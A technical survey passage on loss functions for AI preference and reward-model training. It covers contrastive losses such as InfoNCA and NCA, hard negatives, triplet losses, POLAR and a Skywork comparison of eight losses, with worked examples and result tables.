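Suppose the positive comes from a distribution p₊ and each negative from a distribution p₋. The probability that candidate i is the positive is proportional to p₊(xᵢ) times p₋ for every other candidate. Dividing by the product of p₋ over all candidates leaves p₊(xᵢ)/p₋(xᵢ). The softmax gives the right probabilities when

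s(c, x) = ln (p₊(x|c) / p₋(x)) + constant

where the constant can differ between contexts. Van den Oord and colleagues note that this optimum doesn't depend on the number of negatives. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) extends the derivation to negatives that depend on the search query.

The pair where 70% of judges prefer one response shows the difference. Suppose the positive is the response a random judge picks, and a language model supplies the negatives. If the model writes both responses equally often, the score gap is ln(0.7/0.5) − ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.85, as under the Bradley-Terry loss. But if it writes the majority's choice 90% of the time, the gap is ln(0.7/0.9) − ln(0.3/0.1), or −1.35. The judges' preferences are the same, but the majority's choice now scores lower because it appears so often as a negative. Ordinary preference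 pairs avoid this problem because the negative is always the response the judge turned down.

Van den Oord and colleagues also prove that ln N minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the context and the positive, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. *STAIF* (2026), which applies InfoNCE to DPO's implied scores with several rejected responses per prompt, cites this bound as a reason to use more negatives. However, the proof requires negatives drawn without regard to the context, so it doesn't cover rejected responses to the same prompt. High mutual information also shows only that responses fit their prompts, which doesn't make them good.

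### InfoNCA

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He et al., 2024) uses contrastive estimation to train on ratings as well as preferences. Rating K responses takes K judgments, whereas comparing every pair takes K(K−1)/2.

As in DPO, the goal is the best policy under a KL penalty, π*, which is proportional to π_ref(y|x) e^(g/α) for a rating g and a penalty weight α. Chen and colleagues then set up a classification problem. One of K responses comes from π* and the rest from the reference model, and the task is to identify the first. Since π*/π_ref is proportional to e^(g/α), the probability that it is response i is

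pᵢ = e^(gᵢ/α) / Σⱼ e^(gⱼ/α)

The model's prediction qᵢ is the softmax of the implied scores r = β ln(π/π_ref), and the InfoNCA loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

The loss is lowest when every score gap equals the difference in ratings divided by α. It has the same form as ListNet, although the version Liu and colleagues tested divides each label by the sum of the labels instead of applying a softmax. The table shows the targets when A, C, B and D are rated 9, 8, 7 and 5.

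| Response | Rating | Target, α = 1 | Target, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 66% | 99.995% |
| C | 8 | 24% | 0.005% |
| B | 7 | 9% | almost 0 |
| D | 5 | 1% | almost 0 |

As α approaches zero, the best response's target approaches 100%. With only two responses, the loss then becomes −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is DPO. Chen and colleagues therefore present DPO as a special case of contrastive estimation, derived without a Bradley-Terry model of the judge. They do assume, however, that the ratings are the true rewards.

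### NCA

InfoNCA depends only on differences between implied scores, so, like DPO, it can widen the gap between scores while the chosen response becomes less likely. Chen and colleagues designed a second loss, NCA, to counteract this.

NCA asks whether a single response came from π* or from the reference model. The model's probability for π* is σ(r), which depends on the response's own score instead of a gap. The loss is

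−Σᵢ [pᵢ ln σ(rᵢ) + (1/K) ln σ(−rᵢ)]

The first term raises each score in proportion to its target pᵢ, and the second lowers all scores with equal weight. The two terms balance when rᵢ = ln(K pᵢ). The best-rated response has a target of at least 1/K, so its score settles at zero or above, which makes the response at least as likely as before training. With the ratings above and α = 1, the scores of A, C, B and D settle at 0.97, −0.03, −1.03 and −3.03.

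For a preference pair, with K = 2 and α approaching zero, the loss becomes

−ln σ(r_chosen) − ½ ln σ(−r_chosen) − ½ ln σ(−r_rejected)

This resembles pointwise cross-entropy, but the middle term makes the chosen response's score settle at ln 2, or 0.69, instead of growing without limit. On the 70% pair, the scores settle at +0.34 and −0.51. Their gap of 0.85 is the calibrated value, whereas pointwise cross-entropy gives a gap of 1.69.

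NCA's advantage over DPO is clearest when both responses have already lost probability. If the chosen response's implied score is −2 and the rejected one's is −7, the gap is 5, so DPO pushes the chosen response up with a strength of only 0.007, while NCA pushes it up with a strength of 0.82 (both figures omit the factor β that the losses share). The chosen response can still lose probability under NCA, because a real network's parameters affect many responses at once and other updates may lower it.

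NCA's zero point also depends on where the responses came from. The derivation assumes the reference model wrote them, but many datasets use responses from other models. If all K responses are better than anything the reference model would write, NCA still lowers the probability of the worst ones. InfoNCA doesn't have this problem, because its optimal score gaps depend only on the ratings.

### Results on rated responses

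Chen and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, rated by GPT-4 from 0 to 10. DPO training on this dataset usually pairs the best response with one of the others at random and discards the remaining two. They also tried DPO with three pairs, matching the best response with each of the others, and with all six possible pairs. GPT-4 scored answers out of 10 on MT-bench and judged the comparisons used to calculate win rates on AlpacaEval. The last column shows how people rated answers compared with those of the standard DPO model.

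| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human preference over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | 85.2% | – |
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.6% | – |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

InfoNCA did best on both benchmarks, but human judges liked DPO with three pairs about as much as InfoNCA and NCA. The benchmarks may also favour methods that follow the ratings closely, since GPT-4 produced both the ratings and the benchmark results.

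The gain probably came more from the extra responses than from the exact ratings. By default, the researchers set α to 0.01, so a response rated one point above the others has a target of practically 100%. InfoNCA then amounts to choosing the best of four. When they kept the best response and varied the number of others, the average score out of 100 across both methods and both benchmarks rose from 81.9 with two responses to 82.4 with three and 83.5 with four.

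InfoNCA and NCA both depend on the reference model. Using β ln π as the score instead lowered InfoNCA's MT-bench result from 7.63 to 4.65 and NCA's from 7.52 to 5.82. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate good responses raised them to 7.15 and 6.88. SimPO also works without a reference model, but it divides the log-probability by length.

### Results on reasoning

The second experiment used UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning tasks. InfoNCA is identical to DPO on such pairs, so Chen and colleagues compared only DPO and NCA. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model and the larger Mixtral 8×7B, then measured accuracy on eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics. The table shows accuracy on three of the tests and the average of all eight.

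| Test | 7B, start | 7B, DPO | 7B, NCA | 8×7B, start | 8×7B, DPO | 8×7B, NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (word problems) | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| Average of eight tests | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

On the larger model, DPO lowered the average by 6.2 points, while NCA raised it by 1.6. On the smaller model, NCA scored ten points higher than DPO, but almost all of that difference came from three sets of math word problems.

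The probability of the chosen responses fell during DPO training and rose during NCA training. Chen and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference in accuracy, because the chosen response in a reasoning dataset is often the correct solution. Their explanation fits the two models' training histories, since the larger model had trained on UltraInteract's chosen responses before the experiment and the smaller one hadn't. NCA may therefore have helped the smaller model partly by teaching it to imitate correct solutions, which an added imitation term could also do.

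Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and coding. They suggest that DPO may work better for general instructions, where the chosen response is only the better of two. They also found NCA less sensitive to its settings than DPO, which sometimes failed completely when the model drifted far from its starting point.

### Choosing the negatives

A negative that the model already scores far below the positive has almost no effect on training. In the four-response example, the gradients on a hundred unrelated responses with scores of −4 would add up to less than the gradient on B alone. Random negatives are easy to obtain, but most of them soon contribute very little to training.

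Harder negatives force the model to learn finer distinctions. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes training a separate model to write negatives, with the highest reward for answers that follow the required format and contain plausible reasoning but reach the wrong result. Using these answers as rejected responses improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) uses an InfoNCE-style reward to train a model to use tools, with a parameter that gradually shifts training from easy negatives to hard ones.

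Hard negatives are safest when a program can check the answer, because when people judge open-ended responses, the pairs a model finds hardest often have the wrong label. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with the examples in a different order, and averaged the ten score gaps for each pair. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, meaning the models tended to disagree with labels they had been trained on.

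GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the largest average gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and only 16.4% of those with the lowest gaps. Wang and colleagues then divided the training pairs into ten equal groups by average gap and trained a reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The other models did well, but the one trained on the largest gaps wasn't the best. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, which they attribute to superficial patterns in very easy pairs.

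Reversing the labels of the lowest groups improved the models trained on those groups. The researchers also tried softening doubtful labels and using the average gap as a target margin. They then ran PPO without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The language model's drift accelerated and fluctuated late in training with the plain reward model or with only the target margin added. The drift grew steadily when the reward model's training had corrected or softened the doubtful labels. GPT-4 rated the answers to harmful prompts from these runs much better than those from ordinary training, but the gain on helpfulness was smaller.

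Taking negatives from other prompts requires no labels, but it changes what the model learns. The optimal score becomes the log of the ratio between a response's frequency after this prompt and its frequency overall, which measures relevance. Suppose a short refusal makes up 20% of the good responses to a dangerous prompt and 5% of responses overall. Its score is ln 4, or 1.4. A detailed harmful answer might make up only 0.1% of the responses labelled good for that prompt, but 0.000001% overall. It scores higher, at ln 100,000, or 11.5, because hardly any other prompt would lead to it. The cross-prompt comparisons of Sun and colleagues don't have this problem, because a judge decides which response is better.

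The speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues show a similar shortcut. They trained a simple classifier to recognize speech sounds from the learned representations. The classifier was 64.6% accurate when the negatives came from other recordings of the same speaker, but 57.3% accurate when they came from recordings of various speakers, probably because the network could often identify the positive by the speaker's voice.

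Several methods from 2026 use successful attempts at a task as positives and failed attempts as negatives. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) cites CLIPO and ConSPO as examples that use InfoNCE in reinforcement learning. It criticizes such methods for treating all successful attempts alike, and adds preferences between attempts based on their quality.

### Contrastive terms in reward models

A contrastive loss can also supplement the Bradley-Terry loss. In a reward model trained in the usual way, Wang and colleagues found that the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily. They added a contrastive term to separate them:

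total loss = preference loss + β × contrastive loss

where β is the weight of the added term. One version of the term came from SimCSE, a method for learning sentence representations. The network reads the same text twice while dropout switches off a different random 5% of its units each time. An InfoNCE loss then trains it to match the two resulting hidden states with each other and not with those of other texts in the batch. The other version, SwAV, sorts the hidden states into clusters and trains the network to predict one copy's cluster from the other copy.

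Wang and colleagues applied each method either to the hidden states of single responses or to the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' hidden states. The difference is a natural choice because, with a linear scoring head, the score gap is a weighted sum of the entries of that difference.

SimCSE on single responses gave the best overall result with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Chosen and rejected responses overlapped less, and rewards were more stable during PPO. Language models trained with the contrastive reward models did slightly better in GPT-4's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Each comparison used 100 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The contrastive runs also used half the batch size and applied the preference loss to the extra copies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive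 term.

SimCSE's term uses no preference labels. It separates two good answers as readily as a good one and a bad one, and the preference loss alone determines which scores higher. Its use of cosine similarity may also cause a problem, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1, whereas the Gumbel errors behind the softmax have no upper limit. Erol and colleagues found that the Gumbel assumption fits poorly for the most similar negatives. Their correction improved results on five image benchmarks and on SimCSE sentence representations, but they did not test it on reward models.

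Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, use the preference labels in the contrastive term as well. They train the model to make the hidden states at two points in the chosen response more similar, and to make the hidden states at a point in the chosen response and a point in the rejected response less similar. The aim is for the hidden state partway through a response to indicate whether the response is heading towards a good result.

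They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one. Compared with the Bradley-Terry loss alone, the added term raised AUROC by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two benchmarks that supplied the training problems, and by an average of 0.04 on five others. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy rose by 2.3%. The model's scores for unfinished solutions also became more reliable as more of each solution was included. When taking a majority vote over many answers, they could drop up to 55% of the generated tokens by discarding solutions that seemed likely to fail.

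*When Distance Distracts* (2025) changes how hidden states affect training without adding a contrastive term. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair's update to a linear scoring head depends on the distance between its two hidden states as well as on the score gap. If two pairs have the same gap but one pair's hidden states are ten times as far apart, its update is ten times as large. Very similar responses therefore have little effect on training even when the model ranks them wrongly. The paper normalizes this distance, so the size of an update depends more on the ranking error.

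## Triplet losses

A triplet loss trains a model to place an anchor closer to a positive example than to a negative one, by at least a target margin. It comes from metric learning, which trains networks so that the distance between two items reflects how different they are. Preference models seldom use the loss in its original form, but some keep its three roles of anchor, positive and negative. The main example is POLAR, a family of reward models that score a response by comparing it with a reference response.

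### Distance and target margin

The network turns each item into a vector, called an embedding. If d is the distance between two embeddings, the loss for an anchor a, a positive p, a negative n and a target margin m is

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Suppose the anchor is a reference answer, responses A, B, C and D lie at distances of 1.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.5 from it, and the margin is 1. With C as the positive and B as the negative, the loss is 2.5 − 2.0 + 1 = 1.5, because C should be closer to the anchor than B but is farther away. Training pulls C and the anchor together and pushes B and the anchor apart. With A as the positive and D as the negative, the sum is 1.0 − 3.5 + 1 = −1.5, so the loss is zero and the triplet has no effect on training.

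### FaceNet and the search for hard triplets

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) used the triplet loss to recognize faces. The anchor and the positive are photos of the same person, and the negative shows someone else. The network maps each photo to a 128-dimensional vector of length 1, so squared distances range from 0 to 4, and the target margin was 0.2. FaceNet reached 99.63% accuracy on a standard face recognition test, a record at the time.

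Most triplets soon meet the target margin and stop contributing to training. A batch with 40 photos of each of 45 people contains about 124 million triplets, but a partly trained network can already tell most of those people apart. Schroff and colleagues therefore searched each batch of about 1,800 photos for negatives that were still hard to distinguish from the anchor.

FaceNet, which used a triplet loss to train a face recognition model, did not search the whole training set for the hardest triplets because this would have been too slow and mislabelled or poor-quality photos would have dominated the results. Training on the hardest preference pairs carries the same risk of favouring mislabelled or poor-quality examples.

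Always choosing the hardest negative, even within a batch, can make the network map every face to the same point. All distances are then zero, and every triplet has a loss equal to the margin m. This collapse reduces the loss of any triplet whose negative is closer to the anchor than its positive, because that loss is above m. Schroff and colleagues instead chose "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than m. These triplets have a loss below m, so a collapse would increase it. If m is 0.2 and the positive is at a squared distance of 0.8, the semi-hard negatives lie between 0.8 and 1.0.

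*Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (2016) points out that this search needs large batches to find enough hard negatives, which strains GPU memory. With text, researchers can write hard examples instead. In *Enhancing Idiomatic Representation in Multiple Languages via an Adaptive Contrastive Triplet Loss*, He, Scarton and colleagues (2024) taught a model about idioms using negatives that change only the idiom, such as "house run" for "home run", because unrelated sentences would have been too easy.

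*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) applies the idea to opinions. The hard positive restates the anchor's opinion in new words, and the hard negative keeps the wording but reverses the opinion. On a test made of such triplets, accuracy was 79.9% after training with both kinds, 78.9% with only the negatives hard and 74.1% with only the positives hard.

### Two meanings of "triplet"

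Papers on preference training often call a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response a "triplet". Li and colleagues use the term with their logistic loss with a target margin, and *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) uses it with DPO. The term refers to the data. The loss compares the scores of the two responses and contains no distance to the prompt, so the prompt is not an anchor.

The difference begins with the question that judges answer.

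| Question | Record | What the answer implies |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is better? | Prompt, chosen, rejected | The chosen response has the higher score |
| Which of these two is more like this one? | Anchor, positive, negative | The positive is closer to the anchor |
| Which two of these three are most alike? | Similar pair, odd one out | The similar pair has the smallest of the three distances |

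Two bad responses can be similar, so similarity alone doesn't show which responses are good. A triplet loss therefore captures preferences only if the anchor is an example of what judges want.

In that case, minus the distance to the anchor can serve as the score:

r(x, y) = −d(a, y)

The score gap Δ is then d(a, n) − d(a, p), and the triplet loss becomes max(0, m − Δ), which is the hinge loss. In the example above, the scores of A, B, C and D are −1.0, −2.0, −2.5 and −3.5. Each is 3 below the usual score, so the gaps and hinge losses are unchanged. The triplet loss also has the hinge loss's weakness when judges are divided, because the difference in distances doesn't reflect the size of the majority.

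A single score per response can replace the distances only if every comparison for a prompt uses the same anchor. This rules out using a response as the anchor in one comparison and the negative in another. The score also reaches its maximum, zero, at the anchor, so no response can score higher than the anchor.

With vectors of length 1, as in FaceNet, the squared distance is 2 − 2a·y, where y is now the response's vector. The score is the negative of this, 2a·y − 2, which is a weighted sum of the entries of y minus a constant. This resembles an ordinary scoring head, except that the weights depend on the anchor.

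### Similarity questions before preferences

Similarity questions are useful when people want different things but notice the same features. For example, two people may disagree about how close to a laptop a robot should carry a mug, but both can see that two movements pass equally near the laptop. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used such judgments to train an embedding of robot movements, then used the embedding to learn each person's preferences.

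The researchers had judges watch three movements and pick the two most similar. Neither of the two is a natural anchor, so the loss adds two triplet losses, each with a different one of the similar movements as the anchor. They then trained a reward model on top of the embedding with the Bradley-Terry loss, using ordinary questions about which of two movements a person preferred.

In simulations, artificial judges compared movements by four features, such as the distance to a laptop. With 1,000 similarity questions, the method predicted new preferences better than the alternatives both in a simple grid world and on a simulated robot arm. The alternatives included networks pretrained on the same number of preference questions. A network with random initial weights often did better than these pretrained networks, probably because preferences on a few tasks had taught them misleading features.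 On the robot arm, the method needed more than 100 similarity questions to do better than the alternatives.

Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about a robot arm, with two features to consider. The resulting embedding predicted those features about twice as well as a random network and led to more accurate reward models. The result was nearly the same for people whose similarity answers the researchers left out of training.

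The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Bobu and colleagues had also told participants which two features mattered. Some participants still found it hard to decide which movements were most alike when both features varied. Deciding this requires weighing one feature against the other, so similarity answers may not be fully independent of preferences. The experiments involved robots, not text.

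### POLAR

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained POLAR in two stages. The first uses no human labels and teaches the model to recognize whether the same language model wrote two responses. One language model writes a reference response and a positive, and a different one writes the negative. The loss is

−ln σ(r(x, reference, positive) − r(x, reference, negative))

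This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to scores that depend on a reference. The network takes the prompt, the reference and the candidate response as input in one text, and a linear head returns the score r. The reference serves as the anchor, but the loss has no distance or target margin. Each triplet therefore has some effect on training, however small, whereas the original triplet loss drops to zero once the margin is met.

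The scores don't behave like distances either. If r were a negative distance, an exact copy of the reference would score zero, but in two published examples copies scored 0.690 and 0.467. One example asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". A correct answer in slightly different words scored −1.3, a correct answer that first spelled out the word scored −6.5, and all the wrong answers scored below −9.5. The model scored the wrong answers lowest, but it also heavily penalized a correct answer for looking different from the reference.

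As with InfoNCE, the score learned in the first stage reflects where a response probably came from. The optimal score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the reference's author would write the candidate and the probability that other language models would. Only the second stage uses judgments of quality. Annotators ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts, and the same loss was applied with the best response as the reference, the second-best as the positive and the worst as the negative.

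These annotators judged quality rather than similarity. The two judgments agree if quality is a single scale, because the second-best response is then always closer to the best than the worst is. But no candidate in this data is better than its reference, so training provides no direct evidence about how to score a better one.

The first stage takes much more compute than the second. For the 7-billion-parameter version, Dou and colleagues collected 3.6 trillion tokens from 131 base models (including 78 intermediate checkpoints of one model) and 53 chat models. Training took 175 hours on 912 GPUs in the first stage and about half an hour on 16 GPUs in the second.

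#### Ranking accuracy

To test ranking, the researchers gave POLAR the best response to a question as the reference and had it choose between the second- and third-best. The table shows accuracy for the 1.8-billion-parameter version and for Skywork-Reward-27B, an ordinary reward model that isn't given the reference. The last column shows the accuracy of choosing only by the similarity between OpenAI embeddings of the candidate and the reference.

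| Questions | POLAR-1.8B | Skywork-27B | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 79.8% | 54.8% | 72.9% |
| Creative writing | 85.5% | 56.6% | 78.1% |
| Harmlessness | 74.2% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Language-processing tasks | 68.5% | 71.3% | 62.8% |
| Average of all twelve categories | 74.0% | 72.4% | 65.5% |

POLAR leads by a wide margin in some categories but by only 1.6 points on average, apparently because categories with more questions count for more in the average. In science and creative writing, even embedding similarity beat Skywork by about 20 points, so much of POLAR's advantage there may come from having the best answer as a reference. Giving Skywork the reference in its prompt lowered its average to 70.6%, but Skywork wasn't trained to use one. After the first stage alone, POLAR reached 66.3%, barely more than embedding similarity.

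#### Reinforcement learning

The results in reinforcement learning were stronger. Dou and colleagues trained four language models with PPO on 1.25 million prompts. The references came from GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models. The table shows average scores on 20 benchmarks and includes results for WorldPM-72B, the best of the five ordinary reward models they tested.

| Language model | Before training | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
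|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

Training InternLM3-8B to imitate the references directly left its average at 56.44, so access to good answers alone doesn't explain the gain. The researchers also repeated the InternLM3-8B experiment with parts of the method removed.

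| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry model, no reference | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| With reference, second stage only | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| With reference, both stages | 62.60 | 63.18 |

The first two rows use the same human preferences, and the reference adds one to two points. The unlabelled first stage adds another two to three. Even the smaller gain doesn't come from the loss alone, because the reward model with a reference is also given a strong model's answer when it scores.

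### Token-Importance Guided DPO

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, added a real triplet term, with distances and a target margin, to a version of DPO:

total loss = weighted DPO loss + γ × triplet loss

The weighted DPO loss gives some tokens more influence than others on the implied score. Each token's weight combines how strongly it affects the model's prediction at the end of the response with a bell curve that favours tokens in the middle of the response.

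For the triplet term, the language model being trained generates a new response with the chosen response as context. The new response is the anchor, the chosen response is the positive and the rejected response is the negative. Each token in a response has a value ln(π/π_ref), the change in its log-probability since training began. The distance between two responses is the sum of the squared differences between these values at each position.

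Two unrelated words are at distance zero if both have become twice as likely, so this distance doesn't measure similarity of meaning. When training starts, the model is identical to its reference, so all distances are zero. Because the differences are squared, the gradient of the triplet term is also zero, and the DPO part has to move the model first.

Across three language models and six benchmarks, the full method averaged 62.3, compared with 57.7 for DPO and 62.1 for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The researchers tested the separate parts on one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

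| Version | General | Math | Reasoning | Code | Instructions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.4 | 77.7 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 51.5 | 76.8 |
| Full method | 65.4 | 80.7 | 34.6 | 33.0 | 63.5 | 86.8 |
| No triplet term | 64.0 | 79.0 | 32.0 | 31.0 | 60.5 | 83.0 |
| Equal token weights | 64.0 | 78.2 | 30.5 | 29.0 | 58.0 | 80.0 |

Removing the triplet term lowered scores by 1.4 to 3.8 points, or 2.4 on average. Making the token weights equal lowered them by about 4 on average, so the weights mattered more. The comparison doesn't include plain DPO, which has neither part, so it doesn't show what a triplet term adds to DPO alone.

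### Ordinary preference pairs

There is very little evidence for using a triplet loss on ordinary preference pairs. The pairs have no anchor, so a developer must supply one, and any improvement may come from the anchor rather than the loss. Neither Dou and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compared a distance-based triplet loss with the Bradley-Terry loss with everything else held the same. SIRL uses such a loss, but on similarity judgments, and switches to Bradley-Terry once preferences are available.

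When the anchor is fixed for each prompt, the question is whether a hinge loss works better than a logistic one. The LiPO experiments gave little evidence that it does.

Bradley-Terry remains the usual choice for ordinary pairs, as in the 72-billion-parameter reward model that *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes.

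## Experiments that changed only the loss

Most comparisons between preference training methods change the data, the inputs or the way the model computes a score along with the loss, so they can't show how much the loss itself contributed. The HelpSteer2-Preference and LiPO experiments avoided most of these other changes, but HelpSteer2-Preference tried only three losses on preference pairs, and LiPO trained language models directly. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared eight losses on preference models with a scoring head.

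### Eight losses on the same pairs

Researchers at Skywork AI started from the 27-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 and added a scoring head. They trained it for two passes over about 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets. Almost three quarters of the pairs came from Magpie, a collection in which Llama 3 models write several responses to a prompt and an existing reward model picks the best and the worst.

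Four of the losses were the Bradley-Terry loss, the hinge loss, the squared loss with a target margin, and pointwise cross-entropy. The other four are variations on Bradley-Terry. Focal loss comes from object detection in images, where easy examples can drown out hard ones:

−(1 − σ(Δ))^γ ln σ(Δ)

The first factor shrinks the loss on pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence. With γ = 0, the formula is the Bradley-Terry loss. A variant, focal loss with penalty, uses a different factor:

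−(1 − 2 max(σ(Δ) − 0.5, 0))^γ ln σ(Δ)

Here the factor is 1 for every misranked pair, so the loss on those pairs is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss. For correctly ranked pairs, the factor falls towards zero as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct order.

Another version divides the score gap by a temperature T:

−ln σ(Δ/T)

The tempered log loss replaces the logarithm with a power:

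(1 − σ(Δ)^(1−t)) / (1 − t)

where t is negative. The table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap, with γ = 1, T = 2 and t = −1 as example values.

| Loss | Gap −5 | Gap −0.5 | Gap 1.0 | Gap 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Focal | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Focal with penalty | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Temperature | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
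| Tempered log | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

In the four-response example, focal loss raises the misranked pair's share of the total gradient magnitude from 39% to 60%. The tempered log loss lowers it to 13% and gives almost no weight to a pair that the model ranks badly wrong. That helps if the pair is mislabeled, but if the label is correct, the loss does little to fix the model's error.

The losses also differ on the pair where 70% of judges prefer one response. Focal loss with γ = 1 settles at a gap of 0.48, which corresponds to a probability of 62% under the logistic function. The temperature version settles at 0.85T, so dividing the scores by T calibrates it. The tempered log loss has no finite optimum for a divided vote. With t = −1, training increases the gap without limit if it starts above −0.85. If the gap starts below −0.85, training decreases it without limit, and the model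 increasingly favors the response that most judges rejected.

RewardBench ignores calibration, so these differences don't affect the results directly.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
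| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Squared, with target margin | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry best balances the four categories, but its lead over the next few losses is too small to support a ranking among them. The average weights the categories equally, and Chat has only 358 pairs, so one Chat pair moves the average by 0.07 points. The 0.2-point lead over focal loss equals about three Chat pairs. Without the Chat category, Bradley-Terry would come fourth, behind the temperature version and both focal losses.

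The temperature version gives a rough idea of the noise. Dividing the score gap by T only rescales the scores, so the best possible ranking stays the same, although training can take a different path. Yet the Chat score fell by 1.5 points and the Safety score rose by 0.7, so differences of that size between other losses may also be noise.

The paper gives one result for each loss, without repeated runs. It doesn't state the values of γ, T, t or the target margin, or describe a separate search for each loss's best settings. A model trained with hinge loss could easily score half a point lower if the target margin was poorly chosen.

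### The failure of pointwise cross-entropy on chat

Pointwise cross-entropy was the only loss that did clearly worse than the others. It ranked about 75 more Chat pairs wrongly than Bradley-Terry did, although it had the best Safety score of all eight losses.

Liu and colleagues leave the reasons to future research, but one possible reason is how their safety training data are labeled. A "good" or "bad" label in these data usually describes the response itself. The preferred response is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. A model can learn this rule without comparing two responses.

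In Magpie, a "bad" response is only the worst of several that a capable Llama model wrote, and it might be better than a "good" response to a harder prompt. In OffsetBias, another dataset in the mixture, the rejected responses look well-written but contain specific errors. "Bad" therefore means something different in each dataset, but the model must place all responses on one scale with a common zero point. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't have this problem, because anything that shifts both scores for a prompt equally cancels out.

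This result limits Sun and colleagues' argument that classifying single responses is enough for ranking. Their theorem still holds, but mixing public datasets can make the labels much harder to learn than the order of the responses.

### Overlapping prompts and the effect of the data

While the researchers were writing the paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in one part of Magpie might overlap with prompts in the benchmark. A script that searched for shared runs of words flagged 5,402 training prompts. Removing the matching pairs left 445 pairs in that part of Magpie.

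The researchers retrained the Bradley-Terry model on the remaining 77,000 pairs, and its average rose from 93.8 to 94.3 despite the smaller dataset. They suspect that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. Nobody reran the other seven losses on the cleaned data. The half-point gain is larger than Bradley-Terry's lead over the focal loss, so the order near the top of the table might change if all the losses were trained on the cleaned data.

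The choice of training pairs affected the score more than the choice of pairwise loss. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the same base model scored 88.1 after training on an earlier mixture of 700,000 pairs, 92.6 on the researchers' own 378,000 pairs before filtering, and 93.8 on the filtered 80,000. These scores span 5.7 points, compared with 1.5 points across the seven losses that compare the two responses.

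### The distance between two responses

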